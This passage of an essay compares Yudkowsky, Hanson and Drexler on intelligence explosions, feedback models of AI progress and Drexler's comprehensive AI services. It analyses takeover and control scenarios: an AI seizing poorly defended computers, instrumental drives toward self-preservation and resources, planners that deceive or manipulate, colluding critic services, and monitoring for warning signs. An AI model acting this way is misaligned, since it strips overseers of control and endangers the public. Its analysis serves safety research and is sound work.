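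Yudkowsky did not think that feedback guaranteed rapid progress. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into efficient machine instructions, can process its own code. It may then run 50% faster, but a second pass gains nothing. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for revising its own rules of thumb, improved some of them and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky claimed that when each improvement helps produce the next, the process should either die out like this or accelerate out of control. It would stay between these extremes only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

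The algebra does not support so narrow a keyhole. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, starts from the usual equation for such feedback,

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *A* is the system's ability, *k* is a constant and *r* is the returns to research, or how strongly better AI speeds further improvement. At *r* = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, which in practice means that something outside the equation must eventually stop it. But anywhere between 0 and 1, ability keeps rising by a shrinking percentage. At *r* = 0.5, for example, it grows roughly with the square of time. Only steady exponential growth needs an exact value of *r*.

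Yudkowsky gave a better defence in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, his post of 2 December 2008. He argued that people can follow events at only a small part of the enormous range of possible speeds, so a self-improving AI will probably improve too slowly to notice or too fast to follow. A reader replied that people do all the early work of improving an AI, so the process starts on a human timescale. The record since then favours the reader. AI systems now help to write the code for their successors, and METR's time horizons are growing about twice as fast as they used to, so progress has been neither too slow to notice nor too fast to follow. However, Yudkowsky expected the sharp acceleration only when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it.

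*Hard Takeoff* also describes how self-improvement could speed up without any new insight. An AI that is improving itself too slowly to matter might take over badly defended computers on the internet, or rent a large number of them. Yudkowsky compared this to piling up uranium until a chain reaction can sustain itself. He imagined an AI spreading onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, while brains in the human line took about five million years to grow fivefold. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made the AI improve only ten times as fast, every later improvement would run on the larger machine. But his example starts with a thousand processors, and a system that already fills a large data centre has much less room to expand this way.

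### The jump from ape to human

Yudkowsky's main precedent is the origin of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and had a common ancestor a few million years ago, but only humans build cities. *Surprised by Brains* presents an argument between two observers who have never seen an intelligent species. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees should be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas because they share 95% of the same genes. The believer suggests that a slightly better brain might produce far better results, but cannot say exactly why.

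Yudkowsky draws two lessons from this. The first, which he holds only lightly, is that general intelligence may have a threshold past which a few final changes make a mind far more powerful. The second is that there is little reason to expect sharply diminishing returns just above human intelligence, because natural selection did not meet them on the way there. It exerted roughly constant pressure on the human line, and successive improvements to the brain did not each take ten times as long as the one before. A human brain is only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times as large.

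This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns evolution's trial-and-error search through genes, and the easiest ideas in AI research may still run out. One reader added that conditions may have happened to favour intelligence for a while in the line that led to us, and that only the descendants of such a line would be around to notice.

Hanson told AI Impacts that he reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and cultural evolution came from several modest brain improvements, with no clear difference in architecture. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a single missing piece explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* attributes it to a "whole bag of design improvements", in which one thing led to another. The two disagree about where the resulting power lies. Yudkowsky thinks it lies mainly in the individual brain, and that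 four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. If Hanson is right that it lies largely in what many brains pass on to each other, a single clever machine would not repeat the jump by thinking harder. Today's language models also start with much of what people have passed on, because they learn from human writing, so they cannot gain it a second time.

The precedent is also a poor guide to how fast one winner would pull ahead. A commenter on *Surprised by Brains* pointed out that genes could not cross from early humans to chimpanzees, so a better brain could spread only as humans spread. New techniques also travelled between human groups through imitation and conversation. Humans pulled ahead over a couple of million years because no other species could copy them. In the argument over sharing, Yudkowsky objected that people could not install an AI's improvements in themselves either. But one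 AI developer can install another's discoveries in its own system.

Hanson also doubts that a single discovery could raise intelligence. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, he lists the evidence that believers in a hidden, powerful architecture cite: humans can do many mental tasks, outcompeted other primates, score consistently across different mental tests, and have many reasoning biases that a better design could avoid. He has parodied the inference by imagining somebody who discovers a general theory of "betterness", uses it to improve everything, including the theory, and ends up ruling the world. Nobody fears this, because "better" covers too many unrelated things for one theory to improve them all, and Hanson suspects the same is true of "intelligence".

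One critic called the comparison ridiculous, arguing that intelligence can have mechanisms worth improving even if good tea and good cars have nothing in common. Results from language models partly support this, since training on one task, predicting text, has made them better at translation, programming and mathematics together. But they have improved much faster where a computer can check the answers, so the separate skills that Hanson emphasises have not disappeared.

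### Older kinds of feedback

Hanson's broader reply is that recursion is already common. Tools of one type help improve tools of another, which help improve the first. In posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, Hanson described bursts in which a set of tools improves together unusually quickly. Such bursts usually run out. He counted no more than three in all of history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate, and Engelbart's computing team started none of them.

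Yudkowsky blamed Engelbart's failure on weak feedback, and simple arithmetic shows why he had a point. If better software halves the time for a tenth of an engineer's work, the whole job still takes 95% as long. An improvement to a brain, or to an AI system that does all the thinking, affects every part of the job. But the same arithmetic limits AI research as long as people do some of the work. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, research goes no more than ten times as fast.

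Growth economists have studied feedback loops of this kind for decades. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that more people produce more ideas, which support more people. He found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. But Charles Jones argued in 1995 that ideas also get harder to find, so steady progress may need an ever larger workforce.

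In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to two million years of world output. A single smoothly accelerating curve, the kind produced when *r* is above 1, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. A sequence of three exponential periods, each with its own steady growth rate, had an average error of 1.7%. The table gives the version Hanson preferred in the paper's May 2000 revision. The last row is based on the assumption that the next change in speed would resemble earlier ones.

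| Period | When it became dominant | Doubling time of world output | Speed relative to the period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |
| Possible next period | within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 140 to 250 times |

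The date for industry on Hanson's curve is later than one might expect because the curve allows the old and new economies to overlap for a long time. Output at that date was doubling about every 15 years. In the paper, this rate marks the middle of the transition to a 6.3-year doubling time.

These estimates deserve only modest confidence. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* credits Hanson as the first to study output instead of population over so long a span. But the early output figures are derived from rough population estimates, and two changes of economic period are very few to generalise from. The estimated dates are less reliable than the estimated speeds. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the preferred version would have put the next change in 1976 or 1996.

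Hanson does not dispute rapid feedback. He expects information leaks to stop one project from owning the result, but leaks are harder to rely on when growth is as fast as his own numbers imply. If output doubles every 2.1 weeks, a rival three months behind has about one seventieth of the leader's output. Copying would have to speed up along with everything else for the gains to be shared as widely as in earlier growth periods.

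### What feedback does to a lead

A simple model shows when feedback widens a gap between two projects. Each project's ability *A* grows according to d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*r*. The leader starts at 1.1 and the rival at 1.0, and neither learns from the other.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Time (*t*) | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 times |
| 1 | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.10 times |
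| 1.5 | 1.8 | 350 | 100 | 3.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 83,406 | 400 | 209 times |

For *r* = 1.5, the solution is *A* = (*A*₀^(−1/2) − *t*/2)^(−2), where *A*₀ is the starting ability. The leader's ability becomes infinite at *t* = 1.91 and the rival's at *t* = 2. At *r* = 0.5 the early lead almost disappears, and at *r* = 1 the ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's stays constant.

The rival follows the leader's path and stays behind by about the same amount of time throughout. Getting from 1.0 to 1.1 takes it roughly 0.1 units of time, whatever the value of *r*. If ability at the start is doubling every 3.6 months, one unit is 5.2 months and the delay is about two weeks. With *r* at 1.5, that delay means the leader is 10% ahead at first and has more than 200 times the rival's ability less than ten months later.

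Suppose the rival can copy the leader's abilities after a fixed delay. At *r* = 1, copying within 3.6 months always keeps the rival above half the leader's ability. At *r* = 1.5, copying within about four months is enough to do this at the start, but by *t* = 1.9 the rival has to copy within eleven hours. No fixed delay is short enough for the rival to keep up with a true runaway.

Small differences in resources matter just as much as small differences in ability. If the rival has more computing power, so that its research runs 5% faster at any given level of ability, its curve becomes infinite slightly before the leader's does. The project that is ahead today may therefore not win a runaway, though one project still wins by a wide margin if no advances leak to its rivals.

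These equations treat improvement as continuous, but real AI development comes in rounds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. The paper concludes that a true singularity is much harder to reach than economists' equations suggest.

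Self-improvement can turn a small lead into a large one even without a singularity, because growth still accelerates. Suppose every round takes the same time and adds the square of a system's current ability. A lead of 1.1 to 1 then grows to 1.6 to 1 after three rounds, 6 to 1 after five and 36 to 1 after six.

### Whether the returns are high enough

The equation that Jones introduced shows what *r* depends on:

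d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and *β* is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. When *β* is above 0 and the number of human researchers is fixed, growth is slower than exponential.

The picture changes if AI systems do the research. Let *A* measure how efficiently they use computation, and let *C* be the computing power available. The amount of AI labour is then *L* = *CA*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

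*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Growth runs away if *λ* is greater than *β*, because the extra researchers then more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. With *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5, *r* is 1.25. If ideas get harder to find twice as quickly, so that *β* = 1, *r* falls to 0.75 and growth does not run away.

In their 2025 work on a software intelligence explosion, Eth and Davidson consider a loop in which AI systems find ways to train and run their successors faster, so each generation would take less time than the last. They do not suggest that these savings could continue forever, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expects training time to reach a floor and end the acceleration early. The efficiency measure leaves out improvements in intelligence itself, so the calculation could understate what AI researchers would achieve.

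The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and on a fixed stock of computing power for experiments. Then only half of *λ* feeds back, and *r* becomes 1 + *λ*/2 − *β*. The values that gave an *r* of 1.25 before now give 0.875, so runaway growth no longer occurs. If labour cannot replace experiments at all, the supply of chips limits how fast progress can go.

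Better algorithms weaken this objection, because they also let researchers run a given experiment with less computation. But some experiments have to be large, because the full benefit of an advance like the Transformer appears only at large scale. A laboratory of brilliant AI researchers could therefore still wait months to learn which of their ideas mattered.

METR's time horizons give a crude upper estimate of *r*. Under the equation, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*r*−1). The horizon rose from about 110 minutes to 27 hours, a factor of 14.7, while its doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6, so its growth rate rose by a factor of 1.94. Therefore

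*r* = 1 + ln 1.94 / ln 14.7 ≈ 1.25.

This puts the singularity in August 2028, but the date should not be taken literally. The calculation attributes all of the acceleration to feedback, including any that came from faster growth in spending or the invention of reasoning models. It also compares an older set of tasks with a newer and harder one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an infinite time horizon would not imply infinite intelligence, only that a system never failed at tasks of the kind METR uses. Hanson's data also produced a curve that reached infinity in 2004, and no singularity occurred then.

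More precise measurements would not settle the question either. If ability grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it is still finite at every later date, even though the growth looks explosive. Whether a process runs away depends on its returns at every higher level of ability, which nobody can observe in advance. The paper suggests that developers report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because a shrinking generation time would be a more useful warning.

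AI has started to help improve AI. Researchers used it to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By 2026, AI systems were helping to write the code for new models and running experiments to improve them. Yet models failed METR's test of designing useful evaluations, so people still supply some of the judgement that research requires. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 could be an early effect of AI research assistants, but two years of accumulated human work would also explain it. This evidence is consistent with values of *r* above or below 1.

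### Fast growth without a single winner

Even a high value of *r* produces a single winner only if improvements stay with the project that makes them. Suppose the two projects in the model share every advance, so that each one's growth rate depends on their average ability instead of its own. With *r* = 1.5, both still grow explosively. By *t* = 1.9 their average ability is about 1,500, but the leader is still 10% ahead, as it was at the start.

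Accelerating returns can even favour the rest of the world over a secretive leader. At *r* = 1.5, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of ability, so a pool of projects with a hundred times one project's ability improves ten times as fast. This is the best version of Hanson's reply to UberTool, since a company that seals itself off gives up the pool's faster growth. Its weakness is that a leading laboratory can read its rivals' papers and study their open-weight models while publishing nothing itself, benefiting from their progress as well as its own.

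How far such a laboratory gets ahead depends on the copying lag divided by the generation time. DeepSeek took 130 days to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. If a generation of AI takes six months to build, a rival with that lag is less than one generation behind. If AI researchers cut the generation time to two weeks, the same rival is nine generations behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that generation times will stop shrinking at some point, because improvement loops differ greatly in length. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop producing gains if nothing else changed.

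Even a uniform speed-up would test Hanson's third premise. If AI made research ten times as fast, a developer would make a decade of progress at the old rate each year. A rival that reached the same speed three months later would stay three months behind, but that gap would represent two and a half years of progress at the old rate. If the doubling time before the speed-up was 3.6 months, the leader would be ahead by a factor of about 320. The gap would close once the leader approached some limit and slowed down, unless it had already used its lead.

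The paper proves that ability can become infinite by a finite date even if every round of self-improvement adds the same small amount, provided that the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Hanson could therefore be right that AI advances are individually small, and Yudkowsky right that they will eventually come in rapid succession. Whether there is one winner or many would then depend on whether rivals can copy each round of improvements before the leader completes the next.

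## Drexler's proposal: general ability from many separate services

Drexler thinks the usual picture of self-improvement, in which one AI system rewrites itself, merges the process of developing AI with the systems it produces, which engineers keep separate. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), development speeds up as AI does more of the work, but the resulting systems do particular jobs and don't redesign themselves. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report, defines a service as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time.

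"Comprehensive" services include the service of building new ones, so if no existing service can do a job, the collection can build one that will. The collection is then generally intelligent, although no single service has to be. Drexler (2019) summarised this in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* by saying that the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

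### How the services take on a new task

Translation is one of Drexler's main examples of a service. Suppose a hospital wants to translate its discharge letters, which tell patients how to care for themselves at home, into forty languages.

A conversational service first works out what the hospital wants by asking who will read the letters, whether to simplify them, and what to do if a dose in the original looks wrong. A model of what people approve of, trained on news, law, fiction and other writing, supplies sensible defaults for anything the hospital doesn't specify.

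Next, the system looks for an existing service that nearly fits the task. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, with similar ones near each other, much as online shops match products to customers. A service that translates drug leaflets might be close to the hospital's task and need only some further training. If no service is close enough, a service that builds other services chooses a network design, gathers examples and trains a new translator, which takes longer and costs more. If that fails too, broader research services can look for better training methods.

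Other services then test the translator with inputs that might make it fail, such as rare drug names or ambiguous abbreviations. Once it passes, the hospital starts using a version that no longer changes. Each job ends when the translator returns the translated letter.

A monitoring service collects corrections from every hospital that uses the translator, and the builder trains the next version on them. Pooling corrections helps most with rare errors. If a mistake occurs once in a million letters, a hospital that translates 100 a day will see it about once in 27 years, while a thousand such hospitals will see it every ten days. One correction can fix it for all of them.

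### Learning a task and performing it

Drexler observes that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. These abilities can be separated, though people use the same brain for both, which makes it easy to assume that any intelligent system must keep changing as it works. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Software routinely separates the two. The hospital's translator can work for a year without learning anything, while a separate training process learns from the letters without serving patients, so patients rely on the version that the testers approved.

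The same separation lets AI development speed itself up without any system modifying itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, searching for network designs, building benchmarks and designing chips. Suppose a search service finds a training method that needs half the computation. The service that builds translators can use it, and so can the service that builds search services, so the next search service finds the next improvement sooner. The equations for returns to research describe this same feedback. They depend on how good the available tools are at research, not on whether one system contains them all. CAIS is therefore compatible with growth as explosive as any Yudkowsky describes.

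People can oversee this loop without slowing it down. Drexler proposes that they set its goals and monitor its results from outside, and that they take a larger part in applications, where the work includes finding out what users want.

In Drexler's proposal, agents are among the products that AI services can build. The service that built the translator could also build an assistant that books a patient's appointments for months, and Drexler expects people to want such assistants. He denies only that AI progress requires agents. A system would have to be very good at building AI before it could improve itself into a powerful general agent. Developers who had such a system could use that skill directly to build whatever they wanted, and putting it inside an agent would make their work harder for no obvious benefit.

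As a forecast, Drexler's proposal is weaker than it sounds, because he thinks somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, since so many people want to. He hopes that strong security and advisory services will exist by then. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Shah's summary of Drexler, asked why there would be time to prepare, since somebody could assemble an agent from the services as soon as they were good enough. Shah guessed that Drexler would consider such an agent little more capable than the services around it. Wei Dai replied that ordinary policing would then be enough, and Drexler would have had no reason to discuss special defences at such length. Drexler argues that general agents will take longer because they need conceptual breakthroughs and services do not, but he mostly asserts this without demonstrating it.

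### Computing markets and nanofactories

The idea of dividing computation among services goes back to *Markets and Computation* (1988), which Drexler wrote with Mark Miller. They began by observing that computer science and society both have to coordinate knowledge and action in complex systems, and that society has been working on this problem for millennia. They proposed that programs should buy services from one another, so that prices combine many local decisions into a sensible whole. They called such systems "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace.

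Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, worked out some of the mechanisms. Programs would bid for processor time at auction, so an urgent job could outbid one that could wait. They would also negotiate for storage. Without payment for storage, two pieces of obsolete data on computers with different owners can each prevent the other from being deleted by referring to it. With payment, neither could keep its space unless at least one had a paying customer. CAIS keeps the separate modules but does not depend on prices, so the hospital's translator could use a drug dictionary without paying for it.

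A second precursor is Drexler's work on nanotechnology. His early proposals included microscopic machines that could copy themselves, which led to fears that they might multiply out of control. He later favoured nanofactories, in which fixed machinery makes products and no machine copies itself. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed CAIS on his blog Bayesian Investor, noted that Drexler had removed the "self-" from self-replication and was now removing it from self-improvement. Even without self-replication, factories that make parts for more factories can still multiply very quickly, but their owners have more points at which to stop them.

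### Why services might be safer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals that reach far into the future, whereas the translator's task ends once the letter is translated. Seizing a data centre would take far more resources than any improvement to one translation could justify, and training that penalises wasted computation should remove any tendency to plan such actions. Drexler also draws on Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal, which implies that a highly intelligent system can have small goals. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* makes the same point about a superhuman version of Google Translate, which would still be only a translation app.

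The argument is less convincing when a service produces plans. Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service how to cure cancer. The service may work for an hour and then stop, but its plan could still involve deceiving anyone who might object. Shah thought such dangers would be easier to find in a plan than in an agent's hidden intentions, though he admitted he couldn't really say why.

Drexler's partial answer is for developers to score a planner on how valuable its advice would be if accepted, rather than on results. Suppose people accept a plan with probability *p*, and it is worth *V* if they carry it out. Scoring on results gives the planner *pV* on average, so it gains by manipulating people into agreeing. Drexler's method gives it *V*, whatever *p* is. With *V* = 10 and *p* = 0.5, perfect persuasion would raise the planner's score from 5 to 10 under results-based scoring and leave it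 at 10 under Drexler's. This method removes the incentive to manipulate, but, as Drexler acknowledges, the quality of the plan still depends on how well somebody assesses the options.

His other safety argument is that developers can inspect a service even if nobody understands the numbers inside it. The translator's developers know what they trained it on, and they control what it receives and which other services it can use. A request to a medical dictionary is normal, but a request for patients' bank details would set off an alarm. Drexler's own example of a warning sign is a system that organises food production but starts consulting services for making neurotoxins.

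Separate services can also check each other. If each of five independent critics catches a dangerous mistranslation 70% of the time, all five miss it about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵). Drexler also thinks collusion among the critics would be fragile if they differ in training, knowledge and roles, and any one of them can expose the others. However, five copies of the same model may share a blind spot, and then the chance that all five miss the error could stay close to 30%.

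None of this makes CAIS safe by default. Drexler warns that criminals could use the services, that companies could use them to make products more addictive, and that services working together might behave like an agent nobody intended to build. He also describes how a system with internet access, told to maximise the money in an account, might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

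### Systems that learn while they run

Shah objected that the separation of learning from performing does not cover the case people worry about, in which a system learns or plans while it is running. A network's behaviour can change even when its parameters are fixed, because during training it can acquire a general method of learning from whatever it sees later. If it also has an external memory, it can store what it finds and plan over longer periods.

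If the hospital gives its translator a notebook, the translator can record which phrases each doctor prefers and which warnings patients tend to ignore. After a year, it may leave out warnings that it would have included when the testers approved it with an empty notebook, even though none of its parameters has changed.

Practice in 2026 supports parts of both views. Developers still generally train a model, test it and release a version whose parameters stay fixed during use, then use what they learn from it to train the next. AI development has sped up without any released model rewriting its own parameters as it works. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, suggests that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, and calls the result recursive self-improvement. Even then, the builder and its product would be different systems, as in CAIS. But this separation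 would offer less protection if one model did all the research, coding and testing, and its successor then took over all three. A flaw in the first could pass to the second with no independent service to catch it.

Shah was right about what happens after release. Models pick up new procedures from examples in their input. Many applications save notes from one session and supply them in later ones. Agents make plans, act on them and revise them after seeing the results. A safety test of the model alone therefore misses much of what determines its behaviour, so testers have to examine the model together with its memory and tools.

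This weakens Drexler's argument but doesn't refute it, because he presented learning during use as optional, and it still is. The hospital can wipe the notebook after every letter. If the notes are in ordinary language, staff can also read them, which no one can do with the parameters. But users like assistants that remember them, so developers now have to limit memory deliberately, and doing so often makes the product worse.

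Drexler's picture of many differently built networks has held up less well. In 2026 the hospital would probably give a general language model some instructions and a glossary, and the same model could also answer patients' questions and write the hospital's software. *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that’s good)* is closer to CAIS. It argues that AI companies advance one task at a time: they build a benchmark for a problem, then apply reinforcement learning to a general language model until it does well. On this account the services are real but share an underlying general model, so Drexler's claim that separate services can supply general ability describes how companies organise the work much better than it describes the systems that do it.

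### Where Hanson and Drexler part

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson adopts Drexler's separation of learning from performing and, like Drexler, expects systems of very wide scope to have a lot of internal structure. He thinks critics are too impressed by machine-learning systems that have less visible structure than the programs they replaced. He argues that even the best of those systems had plenty of structure in 2019, and that broader ones would need more.

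Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but Drexler estimated that a $150,000 computer on sale in 2017 might already exceed the brain's basic capacity, leaving only the software missing. He also warned that familiar dangers such as criminal use and economic disruption could arrive sooner than people expected.

A more important difference is who owns the services. Hanson expects them often to come from separate firms, on the economic grounds that a firm usually does better to buy what it needs unless it has a special reason to make it. Drexler's argument is about engineering, and he considers automated research compatible with either strong or weak centralisation. He allows that applying AI to AI research could put the leader in a race far ahead of the second contender. A single company could therefore run every service in the hospital example, keep its best research tools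 to itself and leave its rivals far behind. That outcome would be consistent with CAIS, but it would mean that Hanson was wrong in his argument with Yudkowsky.

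## When one integrated system is cheaper than many services

Hanson's sixth premise is that separate suppliers usually do a large job more cheaply than one integrated system. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he argues that people who expect one AI agent to do everything are making the same mistake as Marx and Engels, who greatly overestimated how easy it is to build a huge firm. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and these monopolists to merge into a few giant firms that would run everything. Many people still find this plausible, much as many expect wars to end with a single empire.

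The old prediction was based partly on efficiency and partly on fears that large firms would collude, exploit their market power and corrupt governments. Hanson sets those fears aside because Drexler's critics mostly argue that one system would do the work better.

### Make or buy

The economics behind Hanson's reply goes back to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist at all if markets work so well. His answer was that using a market has costs of its own. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and check the work. Doing the work inside a firm avoids some of these costs, but managers then have to plan and supervise it, and they do this less well as the firm grows. A firm should therefore make something itself only when

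cost of making it + cost of organising the work < supplier's price + cost of dealing with the supplier.

Suppose a hospital could translate a discharge letter itself for $8 and supervise the work for $1. A translation company charges $6, because it spreads its costs over many hospitals, and the hospital spends another $1 explaining and checking each letter. Buying is cheaper, at $7 against $9. But if doctors keep revising the letters, so that explaining and checking cost $4, buying costs $10 and the hospital should do the work itself.

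Oliver Williamson later worked out when dealing with a supplier becomes expensive. The main danger arises when one side invests in something that is useful only for dealing with the other. A translation company might spend a year learning one hospital's terminology, after which the hospital could demand a discount, or the company could raise its price because nobody else knows the terms. If both sides foresee this, they may invest too little. A contract helps, but it can't cover every case when the future is uncertain. In Hanson's summary, a firm has reason to do work itself instead of buying it when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise, he thinks smaller firms are usually more efficient.

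Each of these factors has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Factor | In a firm | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coordination | Engine and body designers keep changing their plans together | Steps depend on so much shared context that passing it on is slow or loses information |
| Incomplete contracts | Nobody can define good work in advance | Nobody can cheaply test a service's output |
| Specialised investment | A supplier's tools fit only one customer's product | A service trained on one user's data is hard to replace |
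| Separate interests | A supplier cuts corners that the buyer can't see | A service does well on its own test but harms the whole job |
| Spreading costs | One supplier serves many customers | One trained model serves many users |

The last factor can help a specialist with many customers, but it can also help a company that trains one enormous model and sells it for every purpose.

A firm's choice between making and buying is about who owns the parts, but most of Drexler's critics ask whether a system divided into recognisable parts can compete with one that isn't. Economic evidence about firms is relevant to that question only if dividing work between firms has similar disadvantages to dividing it between networks.

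### A century of larger companies

Marx's prediction has been more accurate than Hanson suggests. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. They used the number of companies in each size band to estimate how much of the economy the largest ones held.

| Group | Measure | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
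| Top 1% of corporations | Assets | 70% (1931) | 97% (2018) |
| Top 0.1% of corporations | Assets | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) |
| Top 1% of corporations | Sales | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) |
| 100 largest manufacturers | Manufacturing assets | about 20% (1909) | over 50% (1970s) |

These are large increases, but the top 0.1% still includes many companies. The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the group grew from roughly 460 companies to 5,800. Its average member held about 0.1% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 0.015% in recent years. The rise in concentration is real, since it also appears when Kwon and colleagues follow a fixed number of businesses, such as the 5,000 largest. But studies that follow only a few giants, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. Fairly large companies seem to have a greater advantage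 than they once did, without the very largest having gained a decisive one.

Differences in concentration between industries also support the make-or-buy account. The top 1% of agricultural companies held 33% of that sector's assets in the 1930s and 47% in the 2010s. In manufacturing, the share rose from 67% to 95%. Nearly every sector became more concentrated, but the ranking of sectors by concentration hardly changed in eighty years. This suggests that the nature of the work has a lasting influence on how much companies gain from being large.

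National concentration can rise even as competition increases. If a chain opens a shop in each of a hundred towns that had only one shop, the chain grows large and shoppers in every town gain a second choice. Kwon and colleagues note that concentration in the market for a particular product or place may fall as large firms expand in this way. A general AI model that enters the markets for translation, tutoring and legal research could have the same effect, making AI supply as a whole more concentrated while adding a competitor to each market.

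Some of this growth has causes other than efficiency. Hanson lists several rules that favour large technology firms, including regulations that cost a small firm as much to follow as a large one, taxes on sales between firms but not on transfers within them, and incentives to pool patents. He thinks anyone who fears very large AI suppliers should start by removing these rules.

Marx was therefore right about the direction of change but, at least so far, wrong about where it would end. The data are evidence against inferring from economies of scale that one AI system must take everything. They are also evidence against Hanson's stronger claim that smaller is usually more efficient unless there is a special reason to be big, because such reasons have apparently been common and have become more so.

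### Why critics expect integration to win

Rohin Shah's objection comes from machine learning. Engineers used to build speech recognisers with separate parts for sounds, words and grammar. End-to-end training replaces these with one network that learns directly from recordings and their transcripts. Shah pointed out that this approach had won in computer vision and language, and seemed to be winning in robotics. He expected separate services to come first, because structured systems need less computation, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

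When services in a chain are trained separately, their training can give too little weight to the errors that matter most for the final result. For example, if a transcription service is penalised equally for every wrong word, its training puts no extra weight on drug names, even if the next service uses little else. Training the two together would put more weight on those errors.

Drexler replied that a wide range of tasks contains many different chains from input to output, so nobody can train them all as one. He expects few direct links between skills as distant as organic synthesis and ancient Greek. Shah suspects that this separation partly reflects the limits of human minds. Shah later restated his claim more cautiously. With enough data, computing power and model capacity, he said, an integrated system beats a structured one on the kind of task it was trained for, but harder tasks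 need more of all three. If he is right, structured systems would do the most complex jobs at any given time, and integrated systems would later take over those jobs while people found still harder ones for structured systems. This would continue until AI reached roughly human level.

After long conversations with Drexler, AI researcher Richard Ngo raises several further objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He combines them into a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, but weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

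One reason is that many tasks do not separate cleanly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write the essay. The two services would have to keep passing the full understanding back and forth, so what Coase called transaction costs would be very high.

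Ngo accepts that a powerful AI might consist of modules, but he doubts that people could specify what each module does, or even understand how the modules communicate, without making the system uncompetitive. The human brain has lobes with somewhat different functions, but that doesn't make each lobe a service or make the person safe.

Another objection is that separate services duplicate work. People use the same few faculties, such as memory, language and planning, for most of what they do. If twenty services all need those faculties, building them twenty times is wasteful. Suppose the shared faculties cost 90 units to train and each special skill costs 10. Twenty separate services would cost 2,000 units, while one system with all twenty skills would cost 290. Combining several devices into a smartphone avoids duplication in the same way.

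Sharing the expensive part saves an enormous amount of money, but it does not require one agent. Twenty companies can each add a skill to the same general model, much as thousands of apps run on one phone. The objection is therefore much stronger against twenty networks built from scratch than against twenty services. It also covers only the cost of training. A large general model may need more computation for each answer than a small specialist, so a customer with millions of simple requests could still save money with the specialist.

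Even if the services are cheap, somebody has to combine them. Ngo argues that an overseer that could combine the right modules for any new job would need to understand the world broadly and pursue long-term plans. It might be the kind of agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. In Hanson's market, the overseer would resemble a builder who hires plumbers and roofers instead of doing their work. The builder still needs those trades, so an overseer is compatible with many suppliers, but it could hold most of the power.

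### The cost of waiting for people

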